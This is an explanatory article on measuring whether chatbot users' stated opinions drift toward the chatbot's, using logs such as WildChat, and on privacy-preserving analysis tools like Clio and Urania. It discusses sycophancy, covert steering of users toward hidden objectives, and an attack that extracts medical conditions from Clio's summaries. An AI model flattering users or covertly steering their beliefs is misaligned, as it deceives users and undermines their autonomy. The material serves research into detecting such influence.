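# Detecting stance drift in deployed chatbot conversation logs

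## What stance drift is and how a conversation log could reveal it

Stance drift occurs when the positions a chatbot's users express move closer to those the chatbot expresses. It can happen within one conversation or build up over many. The chatbots considered here are general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which write their replies with a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next). People consult them about homework, code and illness, and sometimes about politics. Movement towards the chatbot's position counts as drift whatever its cause. The chatbot or a newspaper may have persuaded the user, or the user may only have wanted to end the conversation pleasantly.

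Suppose a user opens a conversation by saying that rent control, a legal limit on what landlords may charge, is a bad idea. The chatbot replies that it can work in some cities and gives reasons. They discuss it for a while, and the user's last message on the subject is "maybe it works in some places". Something seems to have changed, but working out exactly what changed and why takes several steps, and each of them can go wrong.

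### Stance

A stance is the position a person expresses on a stated question: for, against or undecided, sometimes with a strength attached. *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models* (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the "external expression" of a viewpoint on a specific target, a description it takes from linguistics, and contrasts it with an attitude, which is a person's private evaluation. The two usually match, but not always. Some of the philosophical writing the paper reviews treats belief as part of stance, but it is useful to keep them separate when working on logs, because a log contains only what people typed. The log shows that the user in the example expressed opposition to rent control, but not whether they hold that view.

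Identifying the target of a stance takes as much care as interpreting how it is expressed. Stance is easy to confuse with tone. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary," which sounds negative but supports the policy. The same words can also express different stances on different questions. Someone can reject "rent control is good policy" and accept "rent control can work in some cities" without contradicting themselves or changing their mind. An analyst who does not fix the question in advance may compare an answer to the broad claim with an answer to the narrow one.

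Suppose the analyst settles on the narrow claim. A common way to record stances on it is the five-point scale used in social surveys, from "agree strongly" through "neutral" to "disagree strongly". The user's opening message probably counts as "disagree", though this is a guess, since they condemned rent control in general and didn't mention particular cities. The chatbot's reply counts as "agree", and the closing "maybe" is around "neutral". The gap is the distance between the user's stance and the chatbot's on this scale at the same moment, and here it has shrunk.

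### Logs and sessions

A conversation log is the stored record of user messages and chatbot replies from ordinary use. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot services, each record holds the complete sequence of turns and, where available, details such as timestamps and links to sources. Without timestamps, nobody can tell whether the user's two remarks on rent control came four minutes or four days apart. A log leaves out most of the person's life, including what else they read that day and whom they talked to.

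*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines a session as an uninterrupted period of conversing, but an analyst still has to decide what counts as an interruption. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) starts a new session whenever at least 30 minutes pass between two consecutive exchanges. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026), a test of how well language models keep track of a user's changing opinions, puts simulated gaps of at least 24 hours between sessions. If the rent control user paused for an hour before making their concession, the 30-minute rule would split the exchange into two sessions, while a 24-hour rule would keep it as one. The same drift can therefore count as happening within a session or across sessions, depending on the cutoff the analyst chooses.

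A session can also cover several topics. A user might ask about rent control, then about a recipe, then about rent control again. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) splits longer histories by topic, treating words shared by consecutive user messages as a sign that the topic has continued. For stance drift, the useful unit is every message that bears on one question, even if the user changed topics in between.

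### Other things called drift

Much of the research that uses the word "drift" describes changes in the chatbot. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona drift" to mean that a model slips out of its usual helpful character and behaves in bizarre or harmful ways. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses the phrase for a model's gradual departure from an assigned role. If the chatbot in the example had begun as a sober explainer of housing policy and finished by talking like a tenants' organiser, that would be persona drift, even if the user's views had not changed.

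A chatbot's opinions can also change while its character stays the same. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) examines how the views a model states shift as text builds up in its context window, the material it takes into account when it replies. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) uses the term "semantic drift" for a change of stance that the chatbot does not acknowledge. In one example, an assistant states that the evidence supports a claim. After the user hints at disagreement, and with no new evidence, it suggests that there is debate.

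The variety that matters most for log analysis is what *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) calls "sycophantic drift", where the model moves towards the user's side. (Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.) This is the reverse of stance drift, but it also brings the two positions closer together. If the chatbot had conceded that rent control nearly always backfires, it and the user would have ended in agreement without the user's view changing. An analyst who checks only whether the user and chatbot end up closer together cannot tell which of them moved.

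Two papers use closer wording but mean something else. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) study messages that pass through AI on the way from one person to another. A language model writes an argument from an assigned stance, a second call to the same model reads the argument and picks a stance from five options, and any mismatch between the two stances counts as drift. The message is distorted, but nobody's opinion changes. Myakala and colleagues do consider the user's opinion, but they use "drift" only for shifts caused by the model's nudging and call shifts caused by evidence "revision". That distinction is sensible, but it makes a poor starting definition for work on logs because the analyst would have to know why a user's words changed before recording that they had.

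### Why look in logs at all

Waiting for users to report a problem, the usual way to find out that a product is affecting them, rarely works for stance drift. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route from a harm to a public incident database as a funnel. Somebody has to detect the harm and recognise that an AI failure caused it. A record has to survive and reach a person who will report it, and then a database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope. Slow, subtle and diffuse harms are the least likely to get through. The rent control user doesn't get past the first step, because as far as they know they had a chat about housing and thought it over. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about its own catalogue of publicly reported AI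 incidents involving children, noting that subtle persuasion accumulates in private and rarely produces an event that anyone could report.

A better complaints button would help only a little, mainly because people find it hard to notice when they are being influenced. *First Impressions* (2026), on AI summaries of reviews, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), on chatbots that steer shoppers towards sponsored products, both describe influence that people largely failed to recognise. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), which argues for collecting users' reports systematically, acknowledges that people may also not file reports because it is too much trouble or because they do not know they can. Asking users afterwards what they used to think would not help much either, because *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe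 and Williams, 2018) found that people tend to remember their earlier beliefs as closer to their current ones. Satisfaction ratings are also unreliable, because somebody who has picked up a false belief without noticing may be happy with the conversation, a possibility that *Who's in Charge?* (2026) takes seriously.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) describes manipulation as, at its core, "hidden influence". *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems that covertly steer a user towards a hidden objective, and treats a shift in belief as one measurable sign of such steering. Stance drift can also happen without manipulation. The rent control chatbot may simply have given its best answer. In either case, users are unreliable at reporting their own drift.

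A conversation log records the user's opening position in their own words, so it doesn't depend on the user's memory, which may adjust that position to match a later one. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, make a similar case for reading logs to find "invisible failures", where something went wrong and the user gave no overt sign of it. One of their examples is a conversation that ends cleanly with the user holding incorrect information. Stance drift can look the same in a log, but it may not be a failure, since the chatbot could be right about rent control.

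Experiments are the other alternative to complaints. They are better for questions of cause, but it is hard to make them realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls for more research on AI influence under realistic conditions, and notes that ethical concerns make manipulation hard to test in such settings. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who know researchers are recording them may talk to a chatbot differently from people who use it for their own purposes. Logs of ordinary use largely avoid both problems, but the analyst cannot control what else is happening in users' lives, and has a duty to protect people who may never have expected an outsider to read what they wrote.

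### From a few lines of text to a claim about influence

Six claims must be true before an analyst can conclude from "maybe it works in some places" that the chatbot changed this person's mind by some means other than teaching them something.

1. The user stated a position of their own. They may instead have been drafting an essay against rent control for a class, in which case the opening line was the essay's thesis and says little about them.
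2. The stance labeller, meaning the person or language model that reads each message and assigns it a stance under written rules, got both messages right. If the user always thought rent control might suit a few unusual cities and the labeller scored the opening message as flat opposition to it everywhere, the result is a false change, one that exists only in the labels.
3. The user's stance moved towards the chatbot's. The chatbot may have been the one that moved, so that a user who stayed put now looks closer to it.
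4. The user's belief moved along with the words. People say "maybe" to be polite, or to get out of an argument they are tired of.
5. The chatbot caused the change. The user may have read a news story over lunch about a city where rent control seemed to be going well.
6. The cause was something other than learning, which is a change of view that responds to relevant and accurate evidence the person has understood. If the chatbot described real housing data correctly and the user followed the argument, then the user learned something.

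Which of these claims an analyst must establish depends on the conclusion they want to draw. To show stance drift, they need only the three claims about whose position it was, how the labeller read it and which way it moved. To say that the chatbot influenced what somebody believes, they must add the claims about belief and cause. To say that the influence was worrying, they need all six. If each claim had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion that stance drift occurred would have about a 73% chance of being true, and the conclusion that the influence was worrying about 53%. These figures are illustrative, and in a real log some claims will be far less certain than others.

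The claims also need different kinds of evidence. An analyst can, in principle, check a label or a direction of movement by having more people read the text, but the user's beliefs are not in the text. Cause is even harder to establish, because it depends on what the user would have said without the chatbot, which no log records. To distinguish learning from other changes in stance, someone has to judge whether the chatbot's evidence was accurate and whether the user took it in. On a contested policy like rent control, well-informed people will disagree about whether the evidence was accurate.

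The errors described so far all involve seeing influence that was not there, but logs can just as easily hide real influence. If a user reads the chatbot's case for rent control, finds it convincing and closes the window, they have changed their mind, but the log records only their opening statement. Mitchell and colleagues make the general point that a user's silence about a psychological state does not prove it is absent. They also worry about persuasion spread over many sessions, which is harder to detect than persuasion within one. The rent control user might concede nothing today and a little next week, then by spring ask for help with a letter to the council in favour of a cap, without any single session looking remarkable. Many other users will ask what rent control does, read the answer and never say what they think of it, which leaves an analyst with nothing to measure.

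## Which logs exist and how often users state a position in them

Chatbot companies keep logs of their own products, researchers have published several large collections, and some users donate their chat histories. In the public logs, most people who ask a chatbot a political question never say what they think about it. The share who do varies between logs because the logs come from different groups of users.

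### Company logs

A company's log records people using its product for ordinary reasons, and user accounts let the company link one person's sessions over months. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used such a log from Bing Copilot, the chatbot Microsoft attached to its search engine. They sampled 11,905 users, identified by account logins and cookies, and took every conversation those users had between April and September 2024, 812,650 in all. This is close to ideal for tracking changes in stance over half a year. But Tomlinson works at Microsoft and Hicke did the research as an intern there, and they cannot release the data.

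Outside researchers mostly depend on the analyses that companies choose to publish, and Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that these often address the company's questions rather than the researchers' own. Anthropic has let three outside teams study their own questions using aggregated results from its logs, but none studied changes in users' opinions.

### Public collections

WildChat is the largest of the public collections, with about 3.2 million conversations in the current release, which runs to July 2025. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to the models behind ChatGPT on a website that required no account. In return, visitors had to agree twice that the researchers could publish their conversations.

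The WildChat website was hosted on Hugging Face, a platform popular with programmers, and Zhao and colleagues think most visitors had some connection to the IT industry. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to type things they would avoid on a site that required registration. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resembled Bing Copilot's heaviest users more than its users overall, with a lot of programming and creative writing and little shopping or travel. Anthropic describes WildChat as skewed towards casual and creative use, which is compatible with that finding because Anthropic was comparing it with Claude, which people use heavily for work.

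WildChat is also the public collection that *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how people's prompting habits form, describes as most suitable for following users over time. Each record includes a scrambled version of the user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), so an analyst can group conversations from the same address. After removing addresses that many people probably shared, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses. That is an average of fewer than 1.4 conversations per address, so at least 62% of the addresses appear only once. An address also doesn't reliably identify one person, because it can change when somebody moves from home to a café, and a whole household may share one.

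Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* partly because companies with large logs tend to keep them private for competitive reasons. The conversations took place between April and August 2023 on a free website where people could try and compare 25 language models. Users consented by accepting the terms of use, and most were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) therefore treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe the models and often open with provocative requests. A user who writes that rent control is a disaster may only want to see how the model responds. Users could also talk to two models side by side, and if the models disagreed about rent control, the user would have no single position to drift towards.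 The conversations came from 210,479 IP addresses, but the published records include no user identifier, so outsiders cannot link one person's sessions.

*ShareChat* consists of 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had made public through share links, which the researchers found with the help of the Internet Archive. These users were not typing for a research project, so the collection avoids the self-consciousness that WildChat's consent screens may have caused. But people decide to share a conversation after it has finished, so its outcome can affect whether it is included. Users who persuaded a chatbot might proudly post the exchange, while users whom the chatbot persuaded might keep it private or post it as a revelation. Nobody knows which is more common, so an estimate of drift from ShareChat could be too high or too low. WildChat avoids this bias because its users consented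 before they typed anything.

ShareChat's conversations are also unevenly split across chatbots, and the dataset is hard to use for tracking individual users. ChatGPT supplies over 70% of the conversations, while *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a filtered release in which only 911 of 129,584 come from Claude. The researchers report a user count only for Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search.

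Anyone can download WildChat or LMSYS-Chat, or search them with *WildVis* (2024), a free tool that can also show the conversation patterns of individual users. ShareChat is also open, but its licence limits it to research. None of the three collections goes past October 2025, so they don't cover the chatbots in use at the end of 2026.

### Donated logs

Some users donate their conversations. *ShareChat* mentions ShareLM, a plugin that lets people contribute their chats to an open collection. Researchers can also recruit donors directly, ask for their full histories and give them a survey. They could then compare what a person typed with what that person says they believe, which neither WildChat nor a company log allows by itself.

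Donated collections tend to be small, and donors usually have a reason to take part. Some take part because something went badly wrong, as with the logs researchers have gathered from users who experienced delusions. Donated logs can show in detail how a conversation went for a particular person, but they are poor evidence of how often anything happens among users in general.

### Politics in 4.3 million conversations

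*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) gives the most thorough count of political stances. It combines all three public collections, which contained 4.30 million conversations after cleaning. Zu classified only the users' messages. A small language model first screened out messages with no plausible political content. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 then each labeled the remaining messages under the same written rules, recording whether each message was political, its topic, and what the user wanted. If the user expressed a position of their own, the models also placed it on economic and social left–right scales. The main results use GPT-4.1-mini's labels, and Claude's serve as a check.

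Zu defines politics broadly enough to include elections and wars, questions about how a welfare benefit works, and requests for help with a complaint to a government office. Even so, only 3.9% of conversations were political. Of the political messages, 64.7% asked for information or an explanation, and most of the rest asked for help with writing or with processing a document. Opinion and argument made up 9.4%. Users expressed a stance of their own in only 11.6% of the political conversations.

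The table gives Zu's figures for each collection. The last column divides the number of stance-taking conversations by the number of all conversations.

| Collection | Conversations | Mean user messages | Political | Political with a user stance | Stance-taking share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 3,176,122 | 1.61 | 104,597 (3.3%) | 8,602 (8.2%) | 0.27% |
| LMSYS-Chat | 991,075 | 2.01 | 38,582 (3.9%) | 4,092 (10.6%) | 0.41% |
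| ShareChat | 129,337 | 4.59 | 24,203 (18.7%) | 6,733 (27.8%) | 5.2% |
| All three | 4,296,534 | 1.79 | 167,382 (3.9%) | 19,427 (11.6%) | 0.45% |

ShareChat conversations are about 19 times as likely as WildChat conversations to contain a political stance. Zu attributes much of this difference to sharing, since people tend to share conversations that are interesting or reflect who they are. The collections also differ in their chatbots and dates, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sharing. None of these rates can be generalized to all chatbot users.

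Zu compared the political label with human coding of 3,000 messages, and the two agreed on 85% of them. The model identified 92% of the messages that the coders considered political, but the coders rejected 23% of those it had labelled political, so the 3.9% figure is more likely to be too high than too low. The coders also checked topics and purposes. For users' positions, Zu reports only how closely the two models agreed with each other (correlations of 0.71 for economic position and 0.75 for emotional intensity). Both models could make the same mistake, so the 11.6% figure is less reliable than the 3.9%.

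In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used a language model to pick out the political conversations among 42,300 WildChat conversations from users in the United States, telling it to ignore passing mentions of politics. It found 1,493, or 3.5%. Zu's figure for North American users of WildChat is lower, at 2.3%, even though Zu defines politics more broadly. One possible reason is that the later part of WildChat contains many prompts written to a template, apparently by people running software through the website. These prompts add to the total, but few of them are political.

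Aldahoul and colleagues kept only the 1,019 political conversations with at most three turns, because they wanted clear opening questions to put to other models. This filter would be a bad choice for studying drift because it removes the 474 longer conversations, where a user has the most opportunity to state a position, hear a reply and state it again.

### From a stance to a possible drift

In WildChat, users take a stance in 8,602 of 3,176,122 conversations, or about 0.27%. Detecting stance drift also requires the user to state a position on the same question again after the chatbot responds.

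Zu did not count conversations in which a user takes a stance more than once, but the published figures give a rough idea of how rare they are. In 83.6% of WildChat conversations the user sends only one message, so there cannot be a second stance. Political conversations run a little longer, but about two thirds of them must also have only one user message, since 2.6% of the single-message conversations are political. If the same proportion holds for the political conversations in which users take a stance, around 2,900 of those have more than one user message. The real number is probably higher, because users take stances more often in longer conversations.

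Those further messages would also have to return to the same question. WildChat's political conversations contain an average of 1.4 political messages from the user, so in most of them the user sends just one. Suppose that in one in ten of the 8,602 conversations, the user states a position on the same question both before and after a reply. This is a guess, and could easily be several times too high or too low. That would leave 860 conversations, or one in 3,700, spread over every political subject and dozens of languages, so a study of one subject, such as rent control, might find only a handful.

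Some of these stances may not be the users' own views. By Zu's figures, WildChat contains about 6,100 messages whose main purpose was to argue a point or mobilise people. There are more stance-taking conversations than that, so in at least 2,400 of those conversations the model detected the user's position in a message with another main purpose, such as asking a question or requesting a draft. People do reveal their views in such messages, but some of these users may be like the student drafting a class essay against rent control.

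Labelling errors are also a bigger problem when stances are rare. If a labeller wrongly found a stance in 1% of the WildChat conversations that had none, it would produce about 31,700 false positives, nearly four for every conversation that did contain one. A company with a billion conversations would have enough cases to study, some 270,000 usable ones at the guessed rate, but the false positives would grow in proportion.

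### What an election did to users' messages

How often users state positions also changes with the news. Zu compared WildChat conversations from shortly before and shortly after the Associated Press called the US presidential election for Donald Trump on 6 November 2024. This comparison relies on the assumption that nothing else would have changed the conversations abruptly at that moment.

Among US users, the share of conversations that were political rose by 3.9 percentage points. The share of political conversations containing a stance rose by 8.5 points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4. Stance-taking also rose by 8.5 points in political conversations about subjects other than the election, so election talk alone doesn't explain the increase. Stances became more heated, by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 3, though that estimate rests on only about 530 conversations.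 Outside the United States, the political share rose slightly, by 1.0 point, but Zu found no clear change in how often users took a stance.

The data warrant some caution. Hicke and Tomlinson excluded WildChat conversations from September 2024 onwards, a period that includes the election, because of the templated prompts. But Zu removed template text and duplicate messages, and found that the total number of conversations did not jump when the election was called. A surge of automated traffic is therefore unlikely to explain the change, especially since it appeared only among US users.

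The study compares conversations before and after the call without following individuals, so it does not show that anyone changed their mind, and Zu does not claim that the chatbot persuaded anyone. For work on drift, the study mainly shows how quickly users' expressed politics can change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. An analyst who compared October with late November might have attributed the change to any model update released in between. Stances are easiest to find just after major news, but outside influences on users are also strongest then.

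### Positions outside politics

People also tell chatbots that they don't need their blood pressure tablets, that a sister owes them an apology, that reading a partner's messages is fine if you suspect an affair, or that their manager is a bully. Each is a stance on a question an analyst could write down, and a chatbot's reply could shift it.

A search limited to politics would miss all of these examples. Zu's rules explicitly exclude office politics, so the manager example would not count, and the models scored users' positions only in messages they had already labelled political. To find non-political stances, an analyst would have to run the labeller over the whole log, identifying stances first and sorting them by topic afterwards.

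It is unclear how often users state a position in these logs, but they do bring personal and consequential matters to chatbots. Zhao and colleagues' sample prompts from WildChat include a question about whether it is wrong to feel depressed. Anthropic reports that in one outside study of Claude's logs, over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, defined as those that affect other people or are hard to undo. Users were most likely to bring these tasks when they wanted professional guidance, especially on legal or financial questions. Zu cites an OpenAI analysis that sorted ChatGPT messages into asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%). The 11% doesn't measure how often users state a position, because someone can express a mood without taking a position, and a question such as "am I wrong to skip the wedding?" may already lean one way.

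Personal stances could matter more than political ones because the user may act on them the same day. A user who comes to agree with a chatbot about their tablets may stop taking them, while agreeing about rent control will probably lead to no action. Personal stances are also harder to study. Thousands of people's views on rent control may fit on one scale, but a view about a user's sister is particular to that user, and the chatbot has heard only the user's side. Few users would want a stranger to read what they wrote about her.

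## Analysing conversations without reading them

A company can analyse conversations without employees reading them by using software to process the text and showing people only results for groups of users. The best-documented system for doing this is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights. Researchers at Google have built a stricter alternative, Urania, with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. Either system could in principle count how many users moved towards a chatbot's position, but both protect users by discarding detail, including much of what an analyst would need to check the count.

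### How Clio works

Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) starts with a sample of conversations and a question, such as what task the user wants help with. A small, cheap version of Claude answers the question for every conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other private details. If the question has fixed choices, Clio tallies the answers. If the answers are free text, Clio clusters them by meaning, and a larger model writes a title and short summary for each cluster.

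Clio then drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, another model rates each summary for privacy, from 1 (points to an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that contain private information. Analysts see only the remaining titles, summaries and counts.

Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations, using a model to judge what counted as private. Private information appeared in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the final cluster summaries. To test accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

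Anthropic also uses Clio to catch people who misuse Claude, and it turns off some of the privacy protections when it does. It sets no minimum cluster sizes, runs no privacy audit, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account for the public, explains that enforcement may require staff to review individual accounts. So the privacy of a Clio study depends on Anthropic's policies as well as on the software.

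### A drift question in Clio

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether users move towards Claude's position on rent control. They could have Claude check whether the user stated their own view both before and after a reply in which Claude took a position. If so, Claude would also label which way the user's view moved. The table shows an invented result for 10,000 conversations about rent control, assuming Claude labels them all correctly.

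| Answer | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The user did not state a view both before and after | 9,900 |
| The view stayed the same | 70 |
| The view moved towards Claude's | 22 |
| The view moved away from Claude's | 8 |

The first option, "no view", is essential. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if Claude has to answer a question for every conversation, it will do so even when the text gives no basis for an answer. In the appendix's example, Claude infers that a user dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. Without a "no view" option, Claude might report changes of opinion on rent control among people who had only asked what it was.

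If Clio required at least 20 accounts per group, it would hide the last row, which the researcher needs to compare movement towards Claude with movement away from it. The researcher could still recover the missing 8 by subtracting the other rows from 10,000. Anthropic knows this is possible and does not consider it a privacy harm unless it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

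Most subjects would have too few conversations to tabulate. At the rate guessed earlier for WildChat, one usable political conversation in 3,700, a random sample of 250,000 would contain about 70, spread over every political subject. The solution is to filter first, as Anthropic did before the 2024 US elections, when it had Claude pick out conversations related to US politics and then ran Clio on those. Collecting 10,000 usable conversations at the guessed rate would mean screening 37 million, which would cost about $18,000 at Clio's 2024 price per conversation. A large company could afford that, but screening would not help with personal disputes, such as a quarrel with a sister, because no group of users shares the same one. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

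Clio also loses each user's history. Each outside study uses its own random sample, and Anthropic relies on this when it argues that nobody could identify users by combining studies. It says it would revisit the argument if it supported research that follows people over time. If a user conceded a little about rent control each week, a study would therefore include at most one of those conversations, which would show little change.

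For a study of drift, the most serious loss is that researchers can't check labels against the text. As with stances in WildChat, false positives at a rate of 1% would outnumber the real cases, here adding 99 to the 30 in the table. Researchers who could read the text would soon notice the errors, but from the totals alone they would conclude that there was a lot of drift.

Clio's published accuracy figures are weak evidence that it can detect stance drift, because they come from questions about topic. Anthropic did not test questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, and warns against citing the figures for them. Nobody has published a test of a question about drift. Tamkin and colleagues compared summaries with 200 real conversations, and the main fault they found was that the summaries left out some of the user's requests when conversations were long and covered several topics.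 Those are the conversations that matter most for drift.

Free-text clusters would be worse than fixed choices for detecting stance drift. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster about users reconsidering their views could grow between January and February even if users hadn't changed. Claude also tends to describe ambiguous behaviour harshly. In one of Anthropic's examples, it describes agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". An analyst who asked Claude to describe how users' views changed might therefore get a cluster labelled as manipulation that consisted mostly of people who had learned something.

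### Three outside teams try it

The three outside teams that studied Claude's logs in 2026 were the Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each got results from about 250,000 conversations held in April and May. The two university labs studied the ordinary Claude chatbot, while METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. None of the teams saw any of the conversations. Anthropic could review their write-ups for privacy, confidentiality, misuse risks and accuracy, but had no say over their conclusions.

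*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the SALT Lab's paper, reports that people led the work in 72% of conversations and tried to recover in 78.7% of those where they ran into friction. Claude made these judgements, so the method can't support the precision that the decimal place suggests. The Oxford lab's early results, the most relevant to stance drift, show that Claude's refusals and disagreements tend to occur in the same conversations as pushback from users. These results don't show who objected first or whether either side gave in.

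In the pilot, Anthropic found that a poorly worded question could put conversations into categories that misrepresented them, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the text. It withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had made the descriptions misleading. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this problem by revising a question many times over several weeks. The outside teams could not do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

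They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's logs, where more of the conversations are about work. Drift would be especially hard to test this way because WildChat has so few usable cases. Researchers could search for them or write artificial ones, but a labeller that handled those well might still fail on conversations with Claude's users.

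### Attempts to break the protections

Before publishing the pilot's results, Anthropic asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to attack them. The researchers had two weeks, the published clusters, a description of the harms Anthropic wanted to prevent and $1,000 of credit for using Claude. They could not identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since it revealed nothing about an identifiable person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. That would improve privacy but make rare subjects even harder to study.

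An earlier attack had been more successful. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA*, first released in March, that someone who adds their own conversations to the log may be able to extract a stranger's medical condition from Clio's summaries. They attacked a copy of Clio on their own computers, targeting 100 invented patients whose conversations they had mixed into a sample of WildChat. The attacker started out knowing each patient's age, gender and one symptom.

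The paper's headline figure, that the attack worked on up to 65% of patients, comes from a version of Clio running on Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models. With Claude models, the best attack named the right disease for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for an educated guess from the same starting facts. Larger logs gave more protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when confident, the attack on the Claude version worked for 26% of patients in a log of 1,000 conversations and 2% in a log of 100,000. Those confident answers were always right, so even in a large log an attacker could correctly identify the disease of a few patients.

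Annamalai and colleagues gave Clio's privacy auditing model 163 cluster summaries from which they had extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the top score for privacy.

The attack undermines the main argument for heuristic protections, which are safeguards that seem sensible and pass tests but have no proof. Tamkin and colleagues argue that several imperfect layers make a leak very unlikely. That is reasonable for accidental leaks, which would have to get past every layer by chance, but an attacker can design one attack to get past them all. This is easier when most of the layers are language models following written instructions.

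When the researchers reported the attack, Anthropic questioned how feasible it was, but acknowledged the general risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Its August appendix calls an attack with planted conversations possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It argues that an outsider would not know a study's question or dates in advance, and that the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information. They also object, correctly, that the Imperial audit does not rule out their attack, since the Imperial team received finished clusters and could not add conversations. Anthropic is probably right that the attack would be difficult in practice, but no published test on a live system shows how difficult.

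The privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines, who blogs as Ted, takes a middle position in his post *Research highlight*. He criticises Anthropic for presenting Clio's design as private in itself without properly analysing possible attackers. But he says Clio may not need a formal guarantee if Anthropic keeps the results to itself and has good internal security. That defence is weaker now that Anthropic has published the pilot's clusters.

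A drift study could reduce the risk by publishing only counts of answers chosen from a fixed list, not written summaries. Annamalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT works roughly this way, using predefined labels and reporting results only for groups of at least 100 users. This approach is unlikely to reveal users' words, although rare combinations of labels can still identify individuals.

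### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a published result, so analysts don't have to rely on judging whether the result looks safe. Suppose an analyst wants to publish the number of users who moved towards Claude's position on rent control. If the analyst publishes the exact number, 22, someone who already knows about 21 of those users can work out the last. The analyst therefore adds a random amount to the count and might publish 19 or 26 instead. The method for generating the random amount can be public, as long as the amount itself stays secret.

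The formal definition compares two logs that are identical except that one record is missing from one of them. For any result the analysis might produce, it requires that

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record) + δ

and the same with the two logs swapped. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. With ε at 1 and δ at zero, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with a person's record as without it. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that the record was in the log could become at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

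This guarantee holds whatever else the observer knows and doesn't depend on a language model following instructions. But the budgets of separate reports add up. If a company published a drift report every month with ε at 1, the total for a user who appeared in all of them would reach 12 by the end of the year. To keep the yearly total at 1, the company would have to make the noise in each report 12 times as large.

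### What Urania gives up

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to the kind of analysis Clio does. Urania also groups similar conversations, but it adds noise to the groups' centres and member counts. A language model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes each group's summary from the most common keywords alone. Because the second model is not given any conversations, it cannot repeat what a user wrote.

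Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. In the table of their results, the second column is the sum of the privacy budgets for each step, and the third is the resulting limit, ignoring δ, on how much more likely including one conversation can make any result.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Limit (e^ε) | Topics covered |
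|---|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | no limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 24 million | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 1.2 million | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 3,000 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 148 | 8% |

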